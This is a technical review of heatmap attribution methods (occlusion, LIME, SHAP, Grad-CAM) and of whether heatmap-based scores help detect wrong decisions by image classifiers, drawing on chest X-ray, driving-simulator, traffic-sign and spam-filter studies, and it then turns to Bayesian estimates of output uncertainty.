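Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slide a grey square over the image and record the probability of the category at each position. In one of their examples, covering a dog's face makes the probability of "pomeranian" drop sharply, and the network classifies the image as "tennis ball" if the ball remains visible. Each position takes one forward pass, so a 16-pixel square moved across a 224 × 224-pixel image takes 196 passes in steps of 16 pixels and 729 in steps of 8. Occlusion can underrate duplicated evidence. For example, hiding one headlight may hardly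 change the probability of "car" while the other is still visible.

LIME hides many parts of the image at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and grey out random selections of them. They then fit a linear model that predicts the network's output from which patches are visible, giving more weight to altered images that are closer to the original. Each patch's coefficient is its heatmap value. The method assumes that the output depends on which patches are visible and that their effects roughly add up. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no selection of patches can explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro".

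SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines the value of a patch as the change in output when the patch is revealed, averaged over every order in which the patches could be revealed. In an invented example, an image has two patches, and the network's output is 0.1 with both hidden, 0.5 with only the left visible, 0.2 with only the right visible and 0.9 with both visible. The left patch adds 0.4 if it is revealed first and 0.7 if it is revealed second, so its value is 0.55. The right patch adds 0.1 if first and 0.4 if second, so its value is 0.25. The two values sum to 0.8, the difference between the output with both patches visible and the output with both hidden.

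Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values combine this exact sum with two other properties. A missing patch gets a value of zero, and a patch's value never falls when the model changes so that the patch contributes at least as much as before. LIME's hand-picked weighting does not guarantee all three. Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the network's output for every combination of patches, over a million for 20 patches, so practical versions use sampling or the network's gradients.

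### What a heatmap costs per decision

| Method | What the map shows | Access needed | Network passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Pixels to which the score is most sensitive | Gradients | One forward, one backward |
| Relevance propagation | Each pixel's share of the score | All weights and activations, and a rule for each layer type | One forward, one backward |
| Class activation map | Where the evidence for and against the category lies | Last feature maps and final weights | One forward |
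| Grad-CAM | Where the evidence for the category lies | Last feature maps and their gradients | One forward, part of one backward |
| Occlusion | Areas that lower the probability when hidden | Input and output | One forward per position |
| LIME | Patches that matter in a local linear model | Input and output | One forward per altered image |
| SHAP | Each patch's average contribution | Input and output; gradients for some versions | 2^M for M patches, fewer with sampling |

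On a graphics processor, Nishankar and colleagues measured 0.0265 seconds per heatmap for Grad-CAM, about 1.5 seconds for LIME and 11 seconds for occlusion. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) reports 0.02 seconds for Grad-CAM, 0.82 seconds for SHAP on superpixels and 1.64 seconds for integrated gradients. Of these methods, only Grad-CAM could keep up with a camera that takes 30 images a second, and it would use most of the time between images.

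Where speed matters less, the extra time may be acceptable. In *MIRROR* (2026), a system for reading X-rays on an ordinary processor, the heatmap added 41 milliseconds to a classification that took about 100. Heatmaps can take much longer for very large images. In *Beyond Occlusion* (2025), heatmaps for 87 scanned tissue slides took 3.3 days with occlusion, or about 55 minutes per slide. A method related to Grad-CAM finished all of them in two hours.

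Published run times for occlusion, LIME and SHAP are a poor guide to a new system because they depend heavily on settings and on the network. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial images, LIME took 28.6 seconds and occlusion took 2.0, whereas Nishankar and colleagues found occlusion slower than LIME. In *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026), occlusion took 36 seconds on an 18-layer network and 123 seconds on a 101-layer one. Measuring computation in forward passes instead of seconds removes much of this variation. For one set of forecasting networks, *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) gives about 2.5 passes for an input gradient, 46 for occlusion and 91 for integrated gradients.

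### From heatmap to score

An invented 2 × 2 class activation map illustrates the scores. Its top row is 4, 1 and its bottom row is 0, 1. The values sum to 6, and if the bias is zero, the class score is their mean, 1.5. In this example, the evidence should lie in the left column. A second map has the top two values swapped, so its rows are 1, 4 and 0, 1. Its sum and class score are the same, but most of the evidence is on the wrong side.

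One check passes if the highest value of the map lies inside the expected region. The original map passes and the swapped one fails. The result is yes or no, so the builder has no threshold to adjust. A large region makes the check easy to pass. Nishankar and colleagues found several combinations of method and network in which the peak fell inside the box around the object in every image, but only 50% to 60% of the maps' total value lay on the object itself.

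*Overlap with the expected region.* A program keeps all cells above a cutoff as the highlighted area, then divides the area shared by the highlight and the expected region by the total area the two cover. With a cutoff at half the maximum, only the cell with value 4 is highlighted. The overlap is 1/2 for the original map and 0 for the swapped one. Lago and colleagues use this measure to compare heatmaps with the known positions of lesions in synthetic mammograms. This measure suits expected regions that are about as large as the object. A compact highlight on a small nodule would score very low against an outline of the whole lung, even though it lies entirely inside.

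*Enrichment.* Chapagai and colleagues divide the share of the map's total value that falls in the expected region R by the share of the image that R covers:

E = (sum of the map inside R / sum of the whole map) / (area of R / area of the image)

Enrichment is (4/6) / (2/4) = 1.33 for the original map and (1/6) / (2/4) = 0.33 for the swapped map. A map with equal values everywhere has an enrichment of 1. Dividing by area matters when a system moves to a new site, where images may be cropped more tightly. If 75% of a map's value lies on the chest, enrichment is 1.5 when the chest fills half of the image but 1.0 when it fills three quarters. The maximum possible enrichment also falls as the region grows. It is 1.33 for a region that fills three quarters of the image, which leaves little room to distinguish a concentrated map from a uniform one.

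The formula requires a map without negative values. Chapagai and colleagues set negative values to zero, whereas Nishankar and colleagues take absolute values. For a map with rows (4, 1) and (0, −2), the first method gives an enrichment of 1.60 and the second gives 1.14.

*Distance from the typical heatmap of the predicted class.* Ferreira and colleagues mention this design in their survey. In a simple version, the builder scales the heatmaps of correctly classified training images so that each sums to 1, then averages them for each class. At run time, the monitor compares a new map with the average for the predicted class, for example by halving the sum of the absolute differences. The result ranges from 0 for identical maps to 1 for maps that don't overlap. If the typical map has the rows 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, 0.1, the distance is 0.13 for the original map and 0.53 for the swapped one. The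 builder doesn't have to specify an expected region, but the average map is only informative if the evidence tends to appear in the same place. That is plausible for a chest X-ray but much less so for a street scene, where a pedestrian can stand almost anywhere.

*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) monitors a network that steers a simulated car. It computes a SmoothGrad heatmap from 20 noisy copies of each camera image and passes it to an autoencoder, a network that compresses the heatmap to two numbers and then tries to restore it. The autoencoder is trained on heatmaps from normal driving and restores unfamiliar ones less accurately, so a large reconstruction error indicates an unusual heatmap. To set the alarm threshold, Stocco and colleagues fit a probability distribution to the errors from normal driving and choose the value that only 5% of them should exceed. The check therefore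 needs no examples of failures, but an alarm by itself indicates only that the heatmap is unusual.

Stocco and colleagues also try two simpler scores, the average value of the heatmap and the average change from one heatmap to the next. In the printed formula for the change score, increases and decreases cancel, so the score equals the change in the average value. It would be zero if the swapped map above followed the original. Stocco and colleagues expect weaker heatmaps before a failure, yet their alarm goes off when the average value is high. Anyone who adopts the average value as a score should therefore check on recorded data whether high or low values precede failures.

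| Invented example | Rows 4, 1 and 0, 1 | Rows 1, 4 and 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Class score | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Peak in left column | Yes | No |
| Overlap with left column | 0.50 | 0 |
| Enrichment of left column | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Distance from typical map | 0.13 | 0.53 |

A score also depends on the attribution method. Chapagai and colleagues computed enrichment with several methods for the same positive findings of their convolutional network. The rank correlation between Grad-CAM and SHAP was 0.66 to 0.79, depending on the site, but LIME's correlations with the other two ranged from 0.06 to 0.45. A builder who changes the attribution method therefore has to set the alarm threshold again.

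### Where the expected region comes from

In heatmap studies, the expected region is often an outline of the object or disease drawn by people. No such outline exists when the system is in use, so a monitor needs a general rule about where evidence can lie, such as "inside the chest", and a segmenter, usually another neural network, to find that region in each image.

Chapagai and colleagues use a segmenter that outlines the lungs and the heart. They draw the smallest convex shape around these outlines, extend it slightly below the lungs to include the pockets at the bottom of the chest where fluid collects, and widen it by 2.5% of the image size. On average, between 96% and 99% of the area that radiologists had marked as diseased lay inside the resulting region, depending on the site. This shows that the region is large enough, but it may still be too large to be useful. The region is the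 same for every finding, so a heatmap for an enlarged heart would pass even if it highlighted the top of a lung.

A segmenter error can make the check raise a false alarm or pass a bad map. Suppose the evidence in the invented example belongs in the left column but the segmenter outlines the right one. The original map then has an enrichment of 0.67 and may cause a false alarm, while the swapped map has an enrichment of 1.67 and passes. If the segmenter outlines the whole image, every map has an enrichment of exactly 1, so the check cannot distinguish them. Segmenter errors may also coincide with classifier errors, because a badly exposed or unusual image can cause errors in both networks.

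A monitor can partly guard against this by checking the outline first. For the two outside sites, Chapagai and colleagues required that both lungs and the heart be present, that the lungs lie side by side and that they fill between 10% and 70% of the image. All but one of 3,720 outlines passed. An outline of normal size in a slightly wrong place would also pass these simple range tests. Chapagai and colleagues report near-perfect agreement with a public collection of outlines, but the same segmenter had produced that collection, so the agreement shows that they ran the segmenter correctly but doesn't show that its outlines are right.

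At the hospital that supplied the training data, 270 of 21,834 images had no usable outline, and Chapagai and colleagues left them out of the analysis. A monitor in operation can't skip such images, so it has to either raise an alarm, which reduces availability, or accept the classifier's decision without a heatmap check.

### Why the heatmap is not a second measurement

In the 2 × 2 example, the map summed to four times the class score. This follows from a general identity for networks that end in average pooling and a linear layer. With N cells in each feature map and a bias b, the class score is

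z = b + Σ_k w_k · (1/N) Σ_(u,v) A_k(u, v).

Both sums are finite, so their order does not matter, and the weights can move inside the sum over cells:

z = b + (1/N) Σ_(u,v) Σ_k w_k A_k(u, v) = b + (1/N) Σ_(u,v) M(u, v).

Rearranging gives

Σ_(u,v) M(u, v) = N · (z − b).

The map's values therefore sum to the number of cells times the difference between the class score and its bias. Zhou and colleagues pool by summing instead of averaging and set the bias to zero, so their map sums to the class score.

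For such a network, the derivative of the score with respect to feature map k is w_k/N in every cell, so Grad-CAM is the positive part of the class activation map divided by N. Because Grad-CAM drops the negative part, the identity no longer holds. For example, a 2×2 class activation map with rows (4, 1) and (0, 0) has a score of 1.25, and one with rows (4, 1) and (0, −2) has a score of 0.75, but both produce the same Grad-CAM map.

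The identity also lets a builder map the margin between two categories. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that most heatmaps address why the network chose a category, but not why it chose that category over a particular rival. With class activation maps, a builder can subtract the map for "cyclist" from the map for "pedestrian". Apart from the biases, the difference sums to N times the margin, so it shows which parts of the image favour "pedestrian" over "cyclist".

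The total or average of a class activation map therefore gives a monitor no information beyond the class score. The same applies to relevance propagation and SHAP, whose values also add up to the output or to its difference from a fixed baseline. Only the location of the evidence can add information, because pooling discards it. The swapped map proves that enrichment is not a function of the score. In practice, the two can be almost unrelated. For positive findings, Chapagai and colleagues found rank correlations between enrichment and the margin of at most 0.15 in absolute value.

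A low correlation does not make the check independent of the classifier, because the map and the score come from the same feature maps and weights. If a network has learned to mistake the shadow of a rib for a nodule, the shadow raises the score and also appears as a bright spot on the map. Occlusion and LIME have the same problem, because they run the same network on altered images. The only outside information in an enrichment check is the expected region, so the check can catch the mistake only if the network's evidence lies outside that region. The shadow of a rib lies inside the chest, so the false nodule would pass the check.

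## How well heatmap checks detect wrong decisions

Results on heatmap checks seem to conflict. On chest X-rays, adding a heatmap score to the network's own confidence barely improved the detection of wrong decisions, but in a driving simulator a heatmap monitor warned early of nearly every failure. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what caused the errors and in what the researchers compared the heatmap with.

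### Chest X-rays at three sites

Chapagai and colleagues trained two classifiers, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, on X-rays from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health. They tested both on 21,834 other X-rays from that hospital, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each X-ray counts as one decision per finding, with eight findings at Stanford and twelve elsewhere, which makes 303,768 decisions per network.

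The team fixed three hypotheses before the analysis:

- Heatmaps for a given finding are less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital.
- Wrong flags have less concentrated heatmaps than correct flags.
- Adding enrichment to the network's confidence improves error detection at a new hospital.

The heatmaps did change between hospitals. For the convolutional network, median enrichment fell significantly for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and rose significantly for none. At Stanford, median enrichment for an enlarged heart fell from 1.94 to 1.71. The transformer's heatmaps became more concentrated for some findings and less concentrated for others. A monitor that collects heatmaps over many patients could therefore detect a change of hospital, but not whether the decisions had become less reliable.

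Enrichment was a poor predictor of which flags were wrong. The table gives the failure-detection AUROC of the margin and of enrichment, each on its own. The last column shows the effect of adding enrichment to a model that already used the margin and the agreement between outputs for an image and its mirror image. Chapagai and colleagues fitted that model on half of the patients at the training hospital and tested it on the other half and at the new sites.

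| Network and site | Wrong flags | Margin | Enrichment | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, training hospital | 5,908 of 9,296 | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Convolutional, Stanford | 226 of 480 | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Convolutional, Hanoi | 656 of 1,160 | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| Transformer, training hospital | 6,267 of 9,603 | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 330 of 679 | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
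| Transformer, Hanoi | 946 of 1,502 | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

No 95% interval for the change extended above 0.0104, so the study can rule out a gain above 0.011.

Enrichment was clearly informative only for the convolutional network in Hanoi, and even there the margin did better. Of that network's flags there, 57% were wrong. Keeping only the half with the highest enrichment lowered this share to 50%, while keeping the half with the largest margins lowered it to 42%. At the training hospital, selecting by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every flag.

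Chapagai and colleagues repeated the test with LIME and SHAP on up to 500 X-rays per site. These methods also detected errors poorly, so Grad-CAM was not the cause of the earlier result. For the convolutional network, the AUROC was 0.496 with LIME and 0.454 with SHAP at the training hospital, and 0.600 and 0.556 in Hanoi. For the transformer, both methods stayed between 0.470 and 0.544 at every site.

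### A relation that reversed between hospitals

The loss of 0.023 in Hanoi occurred because the relationship between heatmap concentration and correctness reversed there. At the training hospital, flags with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong than other flags of similar confidence, so the fitted model gave enrichment a small negative weight. In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated heatmaps were more often right, so the model lowered scores that it should have raised.

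A different mix of findings among the correct flags can produce such a reversal. In an invented example, a network raises 100 flags for an enlarged heart, all with an enrichment of 1.9, and 100 flags for a lesion, all with 1.6. At one hospital, 80 of the heart flags and 20 of the lesion flags are correct. Enrichment then has an AUROC of 0.80 over all 200 flags, although it can't separate correct from wrong flags within either finding. At a second hospital, 20 of the heart flags and 80 of the lesion flags are correct, and the AUROC is 0.20.

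The real data fit this pattern. When Chapagai and colleagues analysed each finding separately, enrichment for the convolutional network had a median AUROC of 0.51 at the training hospital and 0.53 in Hanoi. Enrichment beat chance in 3 of 20 combinations of finding and site, while the margin beat chance in 14. The team thinks the mix of findings probably explains much of the reversal, but the hospitals also differed in label quality and in how they took the X-rays.

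Retuning the check on labelled cases from Hanoi made the weight positive but did not make the check useful. AUROC rose by 0.009, with an interval that included zero. Across all sites, the analysis excludes a gain above 0.024 for flags, even after local tuning.

Heatmaps were more informative about missed findings, where the patient had the disease but the network raised no flag. For the convolutional network, the AUROC of enrichment was 0.351 at the training hospital, 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Hanoi. Values this far below 0.5 mean that missed findings had more concentrated heatmaps than correct negatives. They were near misses, in which the network had found evidence of disease but not enough to cross the threshold. The margin also detects near misses, with an AUROC between 0.697 and 0.842. With local tuning, enrichment still added 0.030 to the AUROC at Stanford and 0.024 in Hanoi for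 the convolutional network, and 0.052 at Stanford for the transformer. Chapagai and colleagues nevertheless recommend using local labels for new decision thresholds and better confidence scores.

The study has limits, most of which its authors state. It tested only one kind of heatmap score, and others, such as disagreement between attribution methods, might behave differently. It did not include attribution methods designed for transformers. Some samples were small, with only 10 lesions and 16 collapsed lungs at Stanford. The team added the per-finding and locally tuned analyses after seeing the main results, so these are exploratory. The study did not test how radiologists would use the heatmaps.

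Using a tighter expected region than the whole chest might catch more errors, but Chapagai and colleagues cite a study that suggests otherwise. In that study, Zain and colleagues compared heatmaps for the Hanoi images with boxes that radiologists had drawn around the disease, and concluded that overlap between the two is not evidence of a correct diagnosis.

### Early warnings in a driving simulator

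Stocco and colleagues report much better results for ThirdEye, their heatmap monitor for a network that steers a car. The network had learned to drive in sunshine. They ran 71 laps in a simulator, during which the car left the road 349 times. The weather or light was very different from the training conditions on 21 laps, and rain, fog or snow ranged from light to heavy on another 30. The other 20 laps were sunny, but the network was faulty, for instance because of wrong labels in its training data.

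For each failure, the team examined a one-second stretch of driving one, two or three seconds before the car left the road. The monitor caught the failure if the highest heatmap score in that stretch exceeded the alarm threshold. The comparison system, SelfOracle, applies an autoencoder to the camera image instead of the heatmap. The table averages the results over the three lead times and uses ThirdEye's change score, which tied for the best overall result.

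| Laps | ThirdEye: failures caught | ThirdEye: alarms that were right | SelfOracle: failures caught | SelfOracle: alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very different weather or light | 100% | 30% | 87% | 23% |
| Light to heavy rain, fog or snow | 96% | 34% | 98% | 23% |
| Faulty network in sunshine | 100% | 69% | 74% | 48% |

ThirdEye still caught an average of 98% of failures three seconds before they happened. Stocco and colleagues summarise performance with F3, a score that combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and gives much more weight to the share of failures caught. A monitor that catches every failure scores 0.81 even if 70% of its alarms are false. ThirdEye averaged 0.85 and SelfOracle 0.57.

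SelfOracle's reported average F3 score may be too low. For the laps with very different weather or light, the reported score is 0.33, but SelfOracle caught 87% of failures and 23% of its alarms were correct, which gives 0.68 by the paper's formula. Averaging over several weather conditions could explain some of the difference, but ThirdEye's reported scores closely match the formula. With 0.68, SelfOracle's average would be 0.69, and ThirdEye's lead would shrink from 0.28 to 0.16.

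False alarms are a practical obstacle. If the check evaluates one-second stretches of driving and 5% of normal stretches exceed the threshold, it will raise an average of three false alarms a minute on a sunny road.

It is also doubtful that ThirdEye recognised the moments before a failure. Its catch rate hardly depended on the lead time, which would be expected if the alarm was on for much of the lap. Stocco and colleagues suggest something similar for the faulty networks, describing their internal uncertainty as always fairly high. The paper is unclear about how false alarms were counted. According to one passage, they come from normal laps, but according to another, the share of correct alarms describes the abnormal laps. If only normal laps counted, a monitor could sound its alarm throughout a snowy lap, and the alarms during stretches that the car drove safely would not count as false.

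SelfOracle was also a weak baseline on the laps with a faulty network. The camera images showed an ordinary sunny road, so its image autoencoder had little to detect until the car was already leaving the road. Stocco and colleagues left the comparison with other estimates of the network's confidence to future work.

### Traffic signs and spam messages

Hacker and Seewig (2023), in *Insufficiency-Driven DNN Error Detection in the Context of SOTIF*, combine heatmap, uncertainty and robustness monitors for a network that recognises traffic signs. The SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality) standard covers hazards that arise even when no component is broken. According to the survey *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), the heatmap monitor computes an occlusion map for each image and measures its Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences)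 from a stored map for the predicted sign. Traffic signs suit this design because every sign of a category has the same layout and a tight crop puts it in the same place.

The distance between a decision's heatmap and the stored map may partly duplicate the network's confidence. Hiding a patch can't lower a probability of 0.5 by more than 0.5. If the stored map comes from images with probabilities near 1, a low-probability decision will tend to have a map with lower values, and so a larger distance, even when its evidence is in the right place. Rescaling the maps before comparing them would remove this effect. Even if the combined monitor works well, the builder would have to test it again without the heatmap part to learn what that part contributes.

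Monitors without heatmaps can catch many errors in traffic sign recognition. In *Reliable Traffic Sign Recognition*, Atif, Zoppi and colleagues simulated camera failures in images from two public collections. Their detectors of corrupted images and likely misclassifications discarded a large share of the images the classifier would have got wrong, but also some it would have got right. A heatmap monitor for this task would have to improve on such detectors.

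*X-MAP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to text messages and emails. Its classifiers, which are simple statistical models instead of neural networks, label each message as spam or legitimate. SHAP scores each word or phrase by its contribution to the label, and an automatic procedure groups the words into ten topics. X-MAP then compares the message's mix of topics with the average mix for correct decisions with the same label. A spam label is suspect if the message's mix differs strongly from that of typical spam.

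On text messages, with a logistic regression classifier, the average difference from the spam profile was 0.21 for real spam and 0.55 for legitimate messages wrongly labelled as spam. The best of eight versions of X-MAP had an AUROC of 0.976 for spam labels, higher than the detectors based on the classifier's output probabilities, but the weakest had 0.83. With a naive Bayes classifier, the probability-based detectors reached 0.982 on spam labels, and no version of X-MAP exceeded 0.948. The probability-based detectors also tended to do better than X-MAP on messages labelled as legitimate. Zhang and colleagues concede that X-MAP does not surpass them numerically, but stress that it can explain why a message is suspect.

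X-MAP can also restore messages that a probability-based detector has rejected. In the test, the detector was set to catch 95% of errors, so it also rejected many correct decisions. With logistic regression, one version of X-MAP restored 903 of the 957 wrongly rejected decisions, but it also restored 78 of the 506 errors that the detector had caught, which raised the number of accepted errors from about 27 to about 105. With naive Bayes, the same version restored 76% of the caught errors. Judging the benefit would require relaxing the detector's own threshold until it accepted as many errors as it does with X-MAP, then counting the correct decisions it still rejected.

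### Why the results differ

Two results count against the idea that ThirdEye works better than the X-ray check because it judges a second of driving rather than a single decision. Heatmaps are noisy, and a longer stretch could let a monitor average out the noise, but then the mean score over each stretch should work well. Stocco and colleagues found that the change score had an F3 of 0.85 with the highest value in each stretch and 0.61 with the mean. X-MAP also judges single messages, and some of its AUROCs are high.

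The cause of the errors better explains ThirdEye's results. Snow or a faulty network affects a whole lap, so a monitor can predict failures by detecting the snow or the fault. Suppose a car drives 100 stretches in sunshine without failing and 100 in snow, 20 of which end in a failure (invented figures). A monitor that detects only snow catches all 20 failures and has an AUROC of 0.78, although it can't distinguish a dangerous stretch in snow from a safe one. The same happened with the heart and lesion flags above, where enrichment identified only the finding. For the same reason, Guérin and colleagues object to judging monitors by how well they detect unfamiliar inputs.

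In the X-ray study, heatmaps changed from one hospital to another but hardly distinguished wrong flags from correct ones within a hospital. Nobody has shown that ThirdEye would do better on the equivalent test, which would compare stretches of driving before a failure with safe stretches in the same weather. Detecting snow may still be worthwhile if the car can respond by slowing down. A builder who only needs to detect snow could also try a detector that works on the camera image and needs less computation.

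The choice of baseline explains most of the remaining differences between results. In Hanoi, Chapagai and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.618 for enrichment and 0.685 for the margin. Without the margin for comparison, enrichment would have looked modestly successful. Zhang and colleagues compared X-MAP with a confidence baseline, and X-MAP did better only for certain classifiers and labels. The ThirdEye study had no such baseline.

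X-MAP had partial success, but it is unclear whether a richer score would help with images. Enrichment measures only how much of the heatmap lies inside the chest, whereas X-MAP compares the whole pattern of evidence with a profile of correct decisions. For X-rays, Chapagai and colleagues cite one attempt, by Ademola and Bodhani, to combine explanation quality with confidence. It brought marginal gains within a single dataset.

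### Tests a heatmap should pass first

A builder should confirm that a heatmap depends on what the network has learned before using it in a check. Some attribution methods produce much the same map whatever the network's weights are. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, cite work in which many methods behaved like edge detectors, which trace the outlines of objects in any image. Such a map can look convincing because the outlines often coincide with the object being classified.

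The weight-randomisation test, which Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018, identifies these methods because their heatmaps hardly change when random weights replace the learned ones. Chapagai and colleagues ran the test on 200 X-rays. After they randomised the final layer and the block of layers before it, the average correlation between the new heatmaps and the originals was −0.01 for the convolutional network and 0.15 for the transformer.

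Randomising only the final layer is an easy test for class activation maps, because new weights in that layer almost always change the map. Randomising earlier layers as well is a harder test. Passing either test shows only that the map depends on the randomised weights.

Agreement between attribution methods is harder to interpret. For the transformer, the enrichment scores from LIME and SHAP had rank correlations of 0.51 to 0.62 with each other, but only 0.08 to 0.22 with those from Grad-CAM. Chapagai and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM was a weak method for this network and relied on the other two. Agreement doesn't prove that LIME and SHAP are right, since two methods can share a weakness.

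Disagreement also doesn't prove that either method is wrong. Suppose a network raises an alarm if it sees smoke *or* flames, and an image contains both. One map might highlight the smoke, another the flames and a third both, and each would show sufficient evidence for the alarm. To study such cases, Schwenke and Atzmueller built datasets from logical rules of this kind, so they knew which inputs mattered. They included inputs that had no influence on the answer, as a baseline for the scores of unimportant inputs. In their earlier work on such data, no method captured all the necessary information in every case, and many gave the irrelevant inputs scores above zero.

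Attribution methods explain one input at a time, and Schwenke and Atzmueller also point out that a score of 5 on one input need not mean the same as a score of 5 on another. A fixed alarm threshold on raw heatmap values requires scores to be comparable across inputs. Enrichment partly avoids this problem because it divides out the overall strength of the map.

Elisha and colleagues test faithfulness by deletion, blacking out the most important 10% of pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. The usual test tracks only the probability of the predicted category. They argue that this can't show whether a heatmap captures what distinguishes that category from a rival, and they propose tracking the difference between the two probabilities.

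This matters for errors between similar categories. Suppose blacking out the highlighted pixels lowers the probability of "pedestrian" from 0.87 to 0.40. If "cyclist" rises from 0.12 to 0.55, the highlighted pixels show what distinguishes a pedestrian from a cyclist. If "cyclist" falls to 0.05 and "post" rises instead, they show only what pedestrians and cyclists have in common. The usual test gives the same result in both cases.

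Duplicated evidence can also distort deletion tests. If the heatmap highlights the smoke and the tester removes it, the flames still trigger the alarm, so a correct heatmap appears to fail. Schwenke and Atzmueller therefore prefer to remove the *least* important inputs first and see how many can go before the network's accuracy drops.

A heatmap that passes all these tests describes the network reasonably well, but only a trial on labelled failures can show whether it helps detect errors. An attacker can still alter such a heatmap without changing the prediction.

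### Finding shortcuts before release

The case for heatmaps is strongest during development. Networks often learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. A network that relies on one can score well on test data from the same source and then fail elsewhere. Its accuracy on that data doesn't reveal the shortcut, but a set of heatmaps that all highlight the same irrelevant object might.

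The paper that introduced Grad-CAM describes a classifier that was trained to distinguish doctors from nurses but generalised poorly. Its heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The training photographs contained mostly male doctors and female nurses, so the network had learned to use a person's apparent gender. Retraining on a more balanced set improved its accuracy and moved the heatmaps towards relevant objects such as a stethoscope. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* describes a similar case, in which Nowak and colleagues used heatmaps to identify spurious detections by a network that locates chargers for electric buses. They then used the maps to modify the training images, which made the network more robust.

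Heatmaps work better during development than in a run-time monitor because the developer can test what they suggest. If a heatmap suggests that the network relies on hair, for example, the developer can change the training data, retrain the network and measure whether its accuracy improves. A misleading heatmap wastes some of the developer's time, whereas in a monitor it could let a wrong decision through.

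However, inspecting heatmaps by eye is slow. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020) calls it expensive and error-prone, and presents HUDD, a tool that automates part of the inspection. HUDD computes heatmaps of the network's internal layers for images that caused errors, and groups images with similar heatmaps. A developer can then look for what the images in each group have in common and add more images of that kind to the training set. HUDD has to start from known errors, so a development team with labelled data can use it, but a monitor in operation cannot.

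Heatmaps cannot reveal some shortcuts because they show where the evidence lies but not which property of the image the network used there. If a network relies on the overall brightness of the lungs, which may depend on the X-ray machine, its heatmap will highlight the lungs, just as it would for real disease. Reviewers may also accept a heatmap because it matches their expectations, a confirmation bias that Schwenke and Atzmueller consider typical of the field.

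Chapagai and colleagues provide evidence of this limit. Their convolutional network missed almost all cases of edema at Stanford, yet the median enrichment of its flags was 1.59, compared with 1.60 at the training hospital. They cite Mamun and colleagues, who similarly found that the share of the heatmap inside the lungs stayed largely stable on X-rays from other sources while the network's probabilities became less reliable. A developer who finds nothing suspicious in the heatmaps therefore still has to test the network on labelled data from the place where it will be used.

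## Estimating the width of the output distribution

A classifier's probability and margin come from one set of weights. Other weights might have fitted the training data about as well and given a different answer, and a single probability doesn't show whether they would. Suppose a network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.70 for a blurred shape at the roadside. In the training data, 7 of 10 similar shapes might have been pedestrians, or 700 of 1,000 (invented figures). If every share from 0 to 1 was equally plausible beforehand, the best estimate is 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.13 in the first case, and 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.014 in the second. Methods for estimating output width try to estimate this difference in uncertainty for a neural network, where similar examples can't simply be counted.

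### Prior, posterior and predictive distribution

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. Henne, Gansloser and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems*, give the standard account. The prior p(θ) states how plausible each setting θ of the weights is before training. Bayes' rule combines it with the training data D to give the posterior:

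p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

Here p(D | θ) is the probability that a network with weights θ gives to the training labels. The denominator p(D) is the integral of the numerator over all possible weights, and it makes the posterior add up to one. For a new input x, the predictive distribution averages the outputs of all these networks, weighted by the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

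In an invented example, the weights have only two possible settings, giving networks A and B, which are equally plausible before training. Network A gives the training labels a probability of 0.02 and network B gives them 0.01, so the posterior probability is 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. If A outputs 0.90 for "pedestrian" on a new image and B outputs 0.30, the predictive probability is 2/3 × 0.90 + 1/3 × 0.30 = 0.70. This average doesn't show how much A and B disagree, so a monitor that needs the width has to keep the separate outputs.

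A real network has millions of weights, so no one can compute the integral for p(D) exactly. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of sampling algorithms, can in theory draw weights from the true posterior, but Henne and colleagues consider it too slow for most deep networks. Practical methods collect T outputs with less computation and treat them as if they came from the posterior.

### Five ways to collect the outputs

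| Method | What varies between samples | Training | Network passes per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | Weights, drawn from a simple fitted distribution | One run with about twice the parameters | T |
| Dropout at run time | Which units are off | One ordinary run with dropout | T |
| Ensemble | The trained network | T runs | T |
| Laplace approximation | Weights, drawn from a Gaussian around the trained ones | One ordinary run, then a curvature calculation | T, or one plus gradients |
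| Altered copies | The input | One ordinary run | T |

With a camera that takes 30 images a second, five passes in sequence leave less than 7 milliseconds for each.

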